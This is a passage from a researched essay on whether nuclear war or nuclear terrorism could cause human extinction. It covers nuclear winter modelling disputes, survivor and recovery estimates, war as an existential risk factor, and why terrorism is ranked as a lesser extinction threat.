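Other modellers think much less soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found milder effects. According to Willis and colleagues, Reisner's team estimated that about 6 percent of the soot reached the stratosphere. Willis and colleagues assume 80 to 100 percent in their own worst case. Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, three leading nuclear winter researchers, published a critical comment on the Los Alamos study in 2019.

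According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the studies mostly agree that a large mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. This depends on how much of a modern city would burn, how fiercely, and what kind of smoke it would make. The great city fires of the past may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed. Nobody knows much about how rubble burns, and a nuclear blast would leave a lot of it.

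Andrew Ross, a historian of science, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally questioned it. He thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their scientists' judgement, and Scouras mentions possible antinuclear bias on the other side. These suspicions might be fair, but they don't help determine how a city would burn.

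The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible, so it did not settle the matter. It found some of the largest uncertainties in the fires and their smoke, and others in how people and economies would respond. It also criticised earlier work for assuming wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, or wars in which each side fired everything it had, when firing about half is more likely. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and wanted different teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do. Its remit did not cover fallout.

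In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to carry out a broader study of the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war. The study will cover the radiological effects that the American study left out, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the study, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the results. The UN last published a study like this in 1988.

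The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025) quotes Masao Tomonaga, one of the panel's leaders and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, as hoping to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race". He told reporters this at the time of the panel's first meeting, before it had done any research. If he meant it literally, existing studies don't support him.

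The argument over soot matters a great deal for how many people would die, but little for whether humanity would go extinct. Reisner and his colleagues predict comparatively mild cooling. Xia and her co-authors estimate that more than five billion people would die, which would leave about three billion of the 8.3 billion now alive. For the population to fall to 44,000, the most cautious estimate of how many people a lasting population needs, only about one in 70,000 of those expected survivors could live.

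### Could the winter be worse than the models suggest?

Willis and colleagues approached the question by comparing a war with the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago. They imagined 50 bombs of 15 kilotons each falling on every city with at least 10 million people. There were 31 such cities in 2016, and on the most pessimistic assumptions each would send up 5.22 Tg of soot:

31 × 5.22 Tg ≈ 162 Tg

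They therefore give the worst case as less than 165 Tg. With the 6 percent rate from Los Alamos, it would be less than 10 Tg. The asteroid put between 750 and 2,500 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, roughly 5 to 15 times the 165 Tg worst case, and it also threw up dust.

This comparison is useful but has some weaknesses. The imagined attack uses only 1,550 bombs, all about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, so a larger attack could produce more than 165 Tg of soot. Willis and colleagues concede in a footnote that attacks on every city of more than a million people could cause a winter in the extinction-level range if all of those cities burned as badly as the worst-case assumptions allow. They consider that implausible, and it probably is, since the worst case would have to occur in hundreds of cities at once. The asteroid is also an uncertain benchmark for extinction, since some people might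 survive even that. And because the darkening levels off as soot increases, five times as much soot would not do five times the harm.

Willis and colleagues quote Robock as saying that after a severe nuclear winter "you wouldn't have any civilization", but that "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way". His opinion carries particular weight because he has spent decades arguing that nuclear winter is real and severe. He worked on both the revived climate simulations and the study of skin cancer, and would be among the first to know of any model in which everyone died.

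Geography is one reason to expect survivors. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions could withstand global catastrophes, points out that most of the likely targets are in the Northern Hemisphere and that many remote islands are unlikely to be targeted. The Southern Hemisphere might therefore fare better. Oceans also hold heat longer than land, which should soften the cold on islands and coasts. Soot would still reach the south, and large numbers of desperate people might try to reach any country that still had food. They could overwhelm its farms and government, but it is hard to see how they would leave nobody alive there.

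Hunter-gatherers also survived severe cold in the last ice age, including its coldest part, and they survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped humans out, as some researchers once thought. But a nuclear winter would arrive much faster than an ice age, and most people today can't hunt or gather. These precedents are therefore better evidence that some small groups would survive than that most people would.

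The famine estimates may also be too low, because they start from food production and a war would do other damage at the same time. High-altitude explosions can send out an electromagnetic pulse that might bring down power grids across a continent. Fallout could kill birds and mammals but spare insects, while fire destroyed vegetation. Some scientists have suggested that such effects would do more harm in combination than the total they would do separately. Hungry people without hospitals would die of diseases they would otherwise survive. These harms make the deaths of billions more plausible, but most of them are worst near the targets or in places that depend heavily on electricity and trade. They would do less damage to a South Pacific fishing village without electricity or trade.

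Nuclear war might also kill everyone through a mechanism nobody has thought of. The Manhattan Project's physicists worried about burning nitrogen but did not anticipate how important fallout would be. Scientists took about 30 years to notice the threat to ozone and nearly 40 to notice nuclear winter. The size of the electromagnetic pulse surprised the Americans who tested a weapon in space in 1962. This history makes Scouras's "no credible scenario" sound too confident. Willis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that no plausible use of past or present arsenals could cause extinction unless someone discovers a mechanism that makes nuclear war vastly more lethal.

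### Larger arsenals and the doomsday machine

The case for survival depends heavily on the size of the arsenals, and countries could build more weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, although most had yields far below a megaton. Willis and colleagues think the American and Soviet factories of the Cold War could have made the 60,000 megaton-sized bombs in Feld's estimate if their governments had wanted them.

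The present build-up is far below that scale. The number of usable warheads rose by 141 in 2025, the ninth yearly rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. At that pace the total would take more than 350 years to reach 60,000, and the average warhead would still have only a fifth of the yield Feld assumed. A serious arms race could add warheads much faster. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, and Kristensen and Korda expect China's arsenal, now about 620 warheads, to keep growing over the next decade.

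Even a very large arsenal might not kill everyone, because military planners choose targets to win wars or deter enemies and have little reason to spread bombs evenly over the Sahara and Siberia. A government that wanted to kill everyone would plan differently. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a "doomsday machine", a weapon designed solely to cause human extinction if anyone used it. He argued that such a machine was physically possible and that a government might try to build one in some circumstances. The most likely motive would be deterrence, since no enemy could hope to win against it.

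RAND's assessment makes deliberate design the main exception to its conclusion. Its summary says that a nuclear war's ecological damage could result in human extinction, but the chapter on nuclear war specifies that someone would have to design and use the weapons for that purpose. Willis and colleagues think a machine for this purpose based on fallout could be practical, although a RAND analyst argued in 1965 that bombs altered to produce exceptionally long-lasting fallout were not practical to engineer. No nuclear power is known to have deployed such bombs. Willis and colleagues add that even if worldwide fallout reached a lethal average dose, it would come down unevenly, and some people in shelters might live.

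## Would civilisation recover after a nuclear war?

A nuclear war that left millions of people alive could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's wide sense. The survivors might never rebuild an industrial civilisation, which would be an unrecoverable collapse. Or they might live as farmers and foragers until a disease or an asteroid killed them all centuries later, in which case the war would still have led to extinction.

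In 2002 Bostrom left open whether survivors reduced to a stone-age life would resist extinction any better than other animals do. He also worried that a primitive society might be unable to regain present technology because modern societies had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach, though he thought surviving records might help. He judged a permanent stall of this kind much less likely than sudden extinction.

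The danger of dying out later depends on how long recovery takes. If survivors faced the same natural hazards as their ancestors, the bounds that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated would apply to them. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance of extinction would be about 2 percent over 2,000 years and 11 percent over 10,000 years. At 1 in 870,000, it would be about 0.2 percent and 1 percent. War survivors might be worse off than their ancestors, with a damaged environment and few of their ancestors' skills, but they would know about germs and crop breeding. Unless they were much more fragile than early humans, they would probably have thousands of years to rebuild.

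### Three collapses

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse of civilisation would kill everyone within about a generation, in one of the few detailed attempts to work out what survivors would do. By collapse she meant that nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stopped working at once for more than six months. She considered three disasters, starting from a world of eight billion people.

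| Killed at first | Other damage | Left alive at first | Her guess at lasting survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 4 billion | millions to hundreds of millions | exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | 800 million | hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | very unlikely |
| 99.99% | the same, after a war with nuclear and biological weapons | 800,000 | tens of thousands | fairly unlikely |

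She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors.

Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from the "grace period", a term she took from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. After a collapse, shops and warehouses would still hold food, and survivors could live on it while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. It is very uncertain how long the food would last. In 2020 she estimated that supplies would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year. But in Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), she said that food shared among half of humanity would last a couple of weeks at most.

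That difference matters a great deal for predicting the death toll but much less for extinction, because food lasts longer when fewer people eat it. A stock that feeds four billion people for one week would feed eight million for nearly ten years, if it didn't spoil. Rodriguez calculated that even the scarcest supplies would last 50 years in theory in her worst case, which assumes that the war destroys 55 percent of them. In practice, most of the food would rot long before anyone ate it.

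Survivors would also need skills that most city dwellers lack. Rodriguez looked at European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, such as the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, who became stranded in the Arctic and never learned to hunt as the Inuit did. But between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers who know how to grow their own food, and others could learn from them or from books. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge that would have saved the explorers. Catching a seal is much harder than reading about how to find its breathing hole, but survivors would also have knives, lighters and plastic sheeting.

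Her main argument against extinction is that survivors would live in many separate groups. If there are n groups, each has the same chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

P(all groups die out) = qⁿ

Suppose 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 it rises to 45 percent, but this oddly assumes that a group ten times larger is just as likely to die out. Rodriguez thought 90 percent was the most anyone should assume for groups of that size, which lowers the chance that all 80 die out to about 1 in 5,000.

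Rodriguez acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter would chill every group at once, and a lingering germ from a biological weapon might reach many of them. If there is a 10 percent chance that some shared cause kills every group, then the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent however many groups there are. The formula is good for ruling out extinction through many separate local misfortunes, but it can't estimate how likely a shared cause is. Rodriguez relies on geography for that. In nuclear winter models, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern.

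She also considered nuclear power stations, which could melt down if people stopped tending them and the backup generators failed. There are about 440 civilian reactors. Chernobyl contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, much of it lightly. Australia covers nearly three million square miles and has one reactor.

Rodriguez described her work as a first step. She spent between one and ten hours on most of the questions and called some of her sources particularly poor. Her conclusion that some people would survive still seems right, because only very large errors could overturn it. The long-run population figures are much less reliable.

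### Island refuges and food without much sun

Islands far from the targets are the places most likely to keep a working society rather than just scattered survivors. In *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes* (2022), New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson looked for island nations that could still feed themselves in a severe nuclear winter. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu came out best.

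Boyd and Wilson then studied New Zealand in more detail and became less confident. The country could probably grow enough food, but it depends on trade, its energy supply is precarious, and it does not manufacture many of the parts its machines need. They concluded that without preparation, its society could break down quickly despite having food. Still, New Zealand has about five million people, and if even one in a hundred survived such a breakdown, 50,000 would remain, which is more than the most cautious estimate of how many people a population needs to last.

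Elsewhere, survival might depend on foods that need little sunlight or warmth. David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after a global disaster. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), he and Joshua Pearce proposed methods including growing mushrooms on dead trees and feeding natural gas to edible bacteria. Seaweed may be more practical. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), by Jehn, Denkenberger and colleagues, simulated its growth and found that it would still grow in tropical oceans. Farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand, including seaweed used for animal feed and biofuel.

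An expansion that fast would need factories, ships and considerable cooperation between countries, all of which a large war would disrupt. This makes it doubtful that everyone could be fed, but it is a much weaker reason to expect extinction, since people in a coastal village can gather seaweed and mussels without industry. Denkenberger told Rodriguez that he did not expect humanity to fall below the minimum needed for recovery, even in quite extreme cases of blocked sunlight.

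### Could the survivors rebuild?

Population could return faster than most people would guess. If a share s of humanity survives and the population then grows at a yearly rate r, the number of years until it regains its old size is

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(1 + r)

Rodriguez and her interviewer, Robert Wiblin, considered several growth rates. The fastest, 2.2 percent, is the world's peak rate in the 1960s.

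| Share killed | Yearly growth | Years to regain old population |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | about 100 |
| 90% | 1% | about 230 |
| 99.999% | 1% | about 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | about 6,900 |

Rodriguez treats population growth of 1 percent a year as normal for farming societies, which is generous. The world's population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year on average between AD 1 and 1700. But those farmers had often filled the good land already, and survivors of a war would have plenty of it once the climate recovered.

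Technological recovery is harder to predict. Rodriguez's best guess is that survivors would regain industry within a couple of thousand years at most. People took tens of thousands of years to get from foraging to industry the first time, but the survivors would know that industrial technology was possible and would have examples of it. Japan modernised very quickly in the late nineteenth century, partly by sending people to Europe to study machines and bring some home to take apart. Some books would survive too. The world has about 120,000 libraries, and although paper rots within years in a humid climate, it can last for centuries in a dry one.

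Some precedents are less encouraging. Europeans made little use of concrete for centuries after the Romans, although Roman concrete buildings still stood in plain view. Small populations can also lose skills, because a small group of learners may not include anyone who becomes as good as the best teacher of the previous generation. Wiblin and Harris give the example of a group of Tasmanians who reportedly lost the ability to make fire and had to fetch it from their neighbours. Rodriguez thinks the most useful knowledge is usually also the most widespread, so a collapse might end brain surgery but would be unlikely to end the belief that germs cause disease. She roughly estimates that the world would start to lose critical specialists once about 99.99 percent of people had died.

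Fuel, which worries Bostrom, is the most serious material obstacle. Most of the remaining oil is hard to reach without modern equipment. Coal is less of a problem. Rodriguez says that one surface mine, which she thinks is in Montana, holds more coal than people burned in roughly the first 60 years of the Industrial Revolution, and that people could dig it out with shovels. Charcoal could replace some of the other fuel, as it does in Brazilian industry today. Ores matter less than fuels because metal can be reused, and the ruins of cities would contain huge amounts of refined steel and copper. Phosphorus for fertiliser is a bigger problem than metal because the old deposits of bird droppings have mostly gone, but farmers managed without them for most of history, with lower yields.

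Civilisation might have to recover more than once, because a rebuilt one could make nuclear weapons again and fight another war. Each recovery would use up more of the easily mined coal, though Rodriguez thinks there is enough for at least one more attempt and possibly several. The obstacle she and Wiblin took most seriously in their discussion was that a new industrial society might burn through the coal because it had too few people to make solar panels or nuclear reactors, and then wreck its climate. It would also inherit the warming that people have already caused. The soot from a war would clear within about a decade, but much of the carbon dioxide would remain, as would any damage to fisheries and forests.

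### What earlier collapses can show

Nobody has ever seen a global industrial society collapse. The evidence comes from regional disasters and from the fall of states that had neighbours.

The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but no major society there collapsed completely. In many regions life improved for the survivors, because labour was scarce and the fields and buildings were intact. A nuclear war would destroy buildings as well as people. Hiroshima lost about 90 percent of its buildings and had trains running again within days, but it had help from the rest of Japan. The western Roman Empire declined over generations, while many people left the cities for the countryside and other states survived elsewhere.

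These cases are good evidence that people usually outlive their governments. They are much weaker evidence that survivors can rebuild complex technology alone, since survivors could nearly always trade and have contact with places that had not collapsed. Many local societies never recovered, and others eventually took over their land, but there would be nobody to do that if every industrial society failed together.

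Luke Kemp, who studies collapse at Cambridge University, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that the fall of past states and empires often did ordinary people little harm. It sometimes left them healthier, because they escaped taxes and domination and could still feed themselves. This suggests that people cope well with losing a state when they can live without one. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because it would probably be global, most people now depend on systems they could not replace, and today's states have nuclear weapons.

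There may be even more uncertainty about how society would respond than about soot. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, asks questions that climate models can't answer: whether countries would hoard food or share it, how mass grief would affect rebuilding, and whether the use of nuclear weapons would weaken the taboo on biological ones. In a review printed with the guide, Scouras is confident that some people would survive, but writes that it is unclear how many centuries a large war would set civilisation back.

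Recovery still looks more likely than permanent collapse. Each obstacle seems more likely to delay recovery than prevent it, and survivors would have a very long time to overcome it. But that judgement rests on a handful of rough studies and poor analogies, so it is much less certain than the judgement that some people would survive.

### War as a risk factor

A nuclear war might also leave the world less able to handle other dangers. Governments that had just fought one another, or expected to, would find it harder to agree on limits for AI or to share samples of a new virus. They would also have stronger reasons to rush new weapons into use.

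Toby Ord calls something that raises existential risk in this way a risk factor. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview from 2020, he proposed measuring one by imagining that it could be removed. For war between great powers, the size of the risk factor over the next century would be

P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe if no great-power war could happen)

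Ord uses "existential" in the wide sense and puts the total risk for the century at about one in six. He guessed that removing the possibility of great-power war would cut this by about a tenth, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. That figure covers more than nuclear war, because it includes the effects of hostility and arms races even if no war breaks out. It is far larger than the 1 in 1,000 he gives for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a guess of 0.05 to 2 percent for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war over the next century, a forty-fold range that reflects how uncertain the risk is.

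Risk factors can overlap, so their sizes don't have to add up to the total risk. Removing war might also remove much of the danger from an AI arms race, so counting both in full would count the same risk twice.

Ord is sceptical of one popular version of the idea, in which two separate disasters strike together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. A risk factor becomes important when it is fairly likely and makes a large risk worse. To use invented numbers, if a great-power war had a 20 percent chance of happening and would raise the risk from AI from 10 to 13 percent, it would add 0.6 percentage points to the total risk, entirely through its effect on AI risk and not through deaths in the war.

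A nuclear war could also reduce the later risk from technology. If it destroyed the world's chip factories and laboratories, it would delay advanced AI and engineered germs, perhaps by generations. The argument that war raises this risk is therefore strongest for a war, or a long threat of war, that leaves the great powers frightened, hostile and still able to do research. For a war large enough to end industrial civilisation, it is hard to say whether the risk would rise or fall.

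Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) go further than Ord. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, they argue that researchers have focused too much on single events that could kill everyone, and too little on slow or indirect routes to the same end. They express existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, where hazard is the outside danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure is how far the two meet. On this view, distrust of governments or unemployment caused by automation could contribute to an existential catastrophe by making people less able to cooperate against another hazard.

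One objection is that the same reasoning makes almost any disaster existential. A recession, for example, weakens governments, and weak governments handle pandemics badly. Ord himself called the idea of risk factors "a dangerous observation" for this reason. He said that better education probably lowers existential risk a little, and that people who care about extinction might use that to justify working on whatever they already liked while neglecting the few dangers that hardly anyone works on.

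Ord answers by comparing how much each risk factor adds to existential risk. He guessed that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage points over the century, less than great-power war does. A recession would presumably add far less. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one, so someone can leave nuclear war off a list of extinction threats and still think that preventing it does more for human survival than deflecting asteroids. Ord's figures imply that it does, though the tenth of total existential risk he assigns to great-power war is a personal guess, for which he gave no calculation.

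## Why is nuclear terrorism ranked below nuclear war?

Specialists consider nuclear terrorism less of an extinction threat than nuclear war mostly because it would involve far fewer weapons. A terrorist group might get one nuclear weapon, or conceivably a few, while a war between major powers would use hundreds or thousands. Many of these specialists have still thought nuclear terrorism more likely to happen.

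In their abstract for the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference, William Potter and Gary Ackerman listed four kinds of nuclear terrorism: scattering radioactive material, sabotaging a nuclear plant, exploding a crude bomb made from stolen material, and exploding a stolen or purchased weapon. Scattering radioactive material would usually cause few or no radiation deaths, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The cleanup and disruption might still cost tens of billions of dollars. Sabotaging a plant could at worst release as much radiation as the Chernobyl accident. Potter and Ackerman concentrated on the two kinds that involve a nuclear explosion, because only those could destroy a city.

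### One bomb in a large city

The National Academies committee writes that a single nuclear weapon can kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, as the bombs of 1945 did. Willis and colleagues say that a large weapon in a densely populated area could kill millions. The estimates differ mainly because the death toll depends on the size of the weapon and the population density of the city.

Joseph Cirincione wrote in a conference abstract that a typical 100-kiloton warhead would kill everyone in a circle 8.6 kilometres across, or about 58 square kilometres. That is roughly 580,000 deaths at 10,000 people per square kilometre, and about 1.5 million at 25,000, a little below the density of Manhattan. These figures leave out later deaths from fire and fallout, but the circle may be too large. In the submarine attack that Cirincione described in Oxford, 48 warheads of about that size kill seven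 million Americans immediately, or roughly 146,000 each.

A terrorist's crude bomb would probably be much smaller. One US government planning scenario assumes a yield of 10 kilotons. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the yield to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with a tenth of the yield would destroy about a fifth of the area. Applying that fraction to Cirincione's circle gives 125,000 to 310,000 deaths.

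Even a bomb that killed a million people would kill only 0.012 percent of humanity. Killing everyone at that rate would take 8,300 bombs, each set off in a place as crowded as the centre of a large city, and most people don't live in such places.

The effects that could reach people elsewhere are also smaller when fewer bombs explode. In Willis and colleagues' worst case for nuclear winter, each 15-kiloton bomb puts about 0.1 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, a fiftieth of the amount in the smallest India–Pakistan war described earlier. By their method for global fallout, a 10-kiloton bomb would give the average person about 0.01 millirem, less than half an hour of natural background radiation. Willis and colleagues leave terrorism out of their chapter on nuclear war because, they write, terrorists would not have arsenals large enough to cause the effects it discusses.

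The political and economic damage could spread much further than the physical damage. The National Academies committee points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led the United States into two long wars. It also raises the possibility that people would give up some civil liberties after a nuclear attack, once they understood that the material for a bomb fits in a briefcase. Bostrom and Cirkovic give 10 million deaths and $10 trillion of damage as examples of a global catastrophe. One terrorist bomb would almost certainly kill fewer than 10 million people, but it might do $10 trillion of damage, which may be why Bostrom and Cirkovic put only a "maybe" beside nuclear terrorism.

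### Motive and material in 2008

Ackerman thought that very few terrorists would want a nuclear weapon. According to Reason, he told the Oxford conference that only jihadists were known to want one, and that al-Qaeda had tried ten times to get material for a bomb. Swindlers had cheated it several times. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Ackerman, 2008), his testimony to a US Senate committee three months earlier, also named Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He knew of no concrete evidence of a nuclear effort by any other group.

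He gave several reasons for the lack of interest. Most groups have easier ways to kill people, and many depend on supporters whom a massacre on this scale would repel. A group that did get a bomb might prefer to keep it as a threat. But he worried that al-Qaeda's restraint was weakening. In 2002 its spokesman claimed a right to kill four million Americans, and a year later a radical Saudi cleric put the permissible number at ten million.

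Ten million people are about 0.12 percent of those alive today, so the goal in even these statements fell far short of extinction. Apocalyptic cults have more worrying goals, because some of them want to hasten the end of the world, but they would still have only the weapons they could steal, buy or make.

The main obstacle for terrorists is getting the nuclear material. Ackerman told the Senate that they could not produce their own highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so they would have to take it from a state or find a supplier. The world had about 1,700 tons of highly enriched uranium in 2008, including 50 tons at civilian sites. Potter thought finished weapons were probably better protected than the material. Both men believed that no state would gain by supplying terrorists, because investigators could easily trace a bomb back to it.

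In November 2007, two groups of intruders got into the Pelindaba nuclear site in South Africa and seized its control room. The authorities arrested them but soon let them go. Potter said that some smugglers of weapons-grade material had received shorter prison sentences than drunk drivers. But the smugglers police had caught were carrying very small amounts.

In *Catastrophic nuclear terrorism*, their chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Ackerman and Potter (2008) considered an attack unlikely in the near future but thought the risk could grow. Bailey reported that Ackerman cited a more alarming figure in their talk, one expert's estimate of a 50 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years.

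The expert was probably Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. In his testimony, Ackerman cited Allison's 2004 book, which put the chance of an attack within ten years at over 50 percent. He also cited much lower estimates: 5 percent from Matthew Bunn, another Harvard specialist, and 1 percent from David Albright, a nuclear weapons analyst. Experts whom Senator Richard Lugar surveyed in 2005 put the chance of an attack by 2015 at just under 30 percent on average. Ackerman declined to give his own estimate.

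### What has happened since

No terrorist has exploded a nuclear weapon. This counts against the highest estimates, though less heavily than one might expect. If the chance of an attack in any ten years is p, and it stays constant, then

P(no attack in t years) = (1 − p)^(t/10)

About 22 years have passed since Allison's book. The chance of no attack in that time was 22 percent if his estimate of 50 percent per decade was right, and 89 percent if Bunn's estimate of 5 percent was right. The absence of an attack therefore favours Bunn's estimate by about four to one, which is meaningful evidence but not conclusive. The risk may also have been high in 2004 and fallen because governments took the warnings seriously.

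In April 2009 President Obama called the possibility of terrorists getting and using a nuclear bomb "the most immediate and extreme threat to global security" (Bunn 2009, *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*). He announced an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. The National Academies committee credits the summits that followed, from 2010 to 2016, with speeding up the removal of material from vulnerable sites, and many countries no longer have any material that could be used in a weapon.

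The terrorist groups changed as well. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the US government judged that al-Qaeda was much less able to carry out a catastrophic attack. The Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and made its own chemical weapons, but there is little public evidence that it seriously tried to obtain nuclear ones.

Security was still uneven when the committee reported in 2023. Some countries did not require any armed guards at nuclear sites. Cooperation between the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear complexes, had almost entirely ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of weapons-usable material that investigators could explain. Rich countries with strict rules had failures too. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three alarmed fences at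 Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reached a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. The site's new alarm system had been producing about ten times as many false alarms as the old one.

Police seized kilograms of stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium several times in the 1990s. The last well-documented seizure of highly enriched uranium that the committee knew of, in Moldova in 2011, involved a few tens of grams. Theft may have nearly stopped, or police may be failing to detect it. Some analysts suspect that enough material for a bomb was stolen in the 1990s and is still missing.

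### Can anyone estimate the probability?

To carry out a nuclear attack, terrorists would have to obtain nuclear material, turn it into a working weapon, get it to a target without being stopped, and decide to use it. The National Academies committee writes that data on the probabilities of most of the later steps "are simply not available". Experts disagree about whether the overall risk is rising or falling.

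Disagreements about the probability of each step multiply into a much larger disagreement about the probability of an attack. Suppose an attack requires five steps. An analyst who gives each step a 50 percent chance gets a total of about 3 percent, while one who gives each step 10 percent gets 1 in 100,000, about 3,000 times lower. The steps also affect one another. For example, a group that thinks it will never find nuclear material has little reason to recruit people who know how to use it.

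The committee concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of either nuclear terrorism or nuclear war. It considers comparisons between policies more useful than a single figure for the whole risk. An analyst may be able to show that one site is better protected than another without knowing how likely a theft is at either. So Allison's 50 percent and Albright's 1 percent are best read as two experts' judgements, not as measurements that later research could refine.

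Fortunately, the comparison with extinction doesn't depend on these numbers. Even if an attack were certain, one bomb could not kill everyone.

### An attack mistaken for a state's

A terrorist bomb might do far more harm if it started a nuclear war. Ackerman mentioned in his testimony that terrorists might try to start one by deception, but he set the possibility aside. A war could also start by accident if a government misread an attack by terrorists who had not meant to provoke one.

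A terrorist bomb could lead to nuclear war only if the government it struck blamed a nuclear-armed state. A smuggled bomb leaves no missile track, so satellites and radars would show no wider attack under way. A state that fired a single weapon at a nuclear power would also invite retaliation from the forces it had left intact. However, Willis and colleagues note that a state might smuggle a bomb into an enemy's capital to kill its leaders at the start of a war. An explosion in Washington or Moscow during a crisis could look like such an attack.

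With time, investigators could study the debris to find out where the material came from. The National Academies committee doubts that an attacker could easily shift the blame to another country, given what intelligence agencies can do. But the material's origin doesn't prove who used it. If thieves had taken it from a Russian site, investigators would correctly trace it to Russia even though the Russian government had no part in the attack.

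The government would then have to strike back before it was sure. The American economist Thomas Schelling described how this could happen when two countries each fear a surprise attack and would rather strike first than second. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile and urged President Yeltsin to attack, but he held off. In January 2018 a false warning of a North Korean missile went out in Hawaii. The US government did not overreact, because other sensors showed no attack, the officers on duty quickly admitted their mistake, and officials did not expect North Korea to attack Hawaii.

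North Korea would have weaker protection against a similar mistake, since it has fewer sensors and its officers might be afraid to admit an error. These cases are also only partly reassuring about terrorism, because nothing had exploded, and leaders who had just lost a city would find it much harder to wait. The strongest reason to wait is that American and Russian nuclear forces would largely survive a first strike, so neither government would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting more than a few minutes.

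Finally, the wrongly blamed country would have to fire back, and the exchange would have to keep growing. Both governments could still stop after a few explosions, although no one has ever had to try to stop a nuclear exchange.

Terrorism is probably more likely to start a nuclear war between India and Pakistan than between any other countries, and the terrorists would not need a nuclear bomb. If India blamed Pakistan for an ordinary terrorist attack, Indian troops might cross the border. Pakistan might use short-range nuclear weapons to stop them, India might answer with a full nuclear strike, and Pakistan would retaliate with whatever it had left. The National Academies committee thinks such a war could draw in Russia or the United States. Identifying the attackers more accurately would not necessarily prevent this war, because India might be right about who was behind the attack.

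However the war began, it would use the same arsenals as any other nuclear war. The chance of extinction by this route is

P(extinction) = P(terrorist attack) × P(nuclear war, given the attack) × P(extinction, given the war)

The risk of extinction from nuclear wars started by terrorists can't exceed the total risk from nuclear war, because it is part of that total. To take invented numbers, if terrorists have a 10 percent chance of exploding a nuclear bomb this century, such a bomb has a 1 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and one such war in a thousand would lead to extinction, the risk is one in a million. Participants in the conference's informal survey gave nuclear terrorism a 0.03 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. If one war in a thousand led to extinction, their estimate would require a 30 percent chance of a terrorist-triggered war.

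### Likelier, and further from extinction

How likely a threat is doesn't determine how much harm it could do. In Lugar's survey, 79 percent of the experts who responded thought that if anyone used a nuclear weapon before 2015, it would more likely be terrorists than a government. They could believe this and still agree with the Oxford speakers that terrorism was the lesser danger to humanity as a whole.

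The same pattern appears within nuclear terrorism. NTI's *Foreword* (2004) to a study by Potter and his colleagues describes an attack with a weapon stolen or bought from a state's arsenal as the most destructive kind and the least likely.

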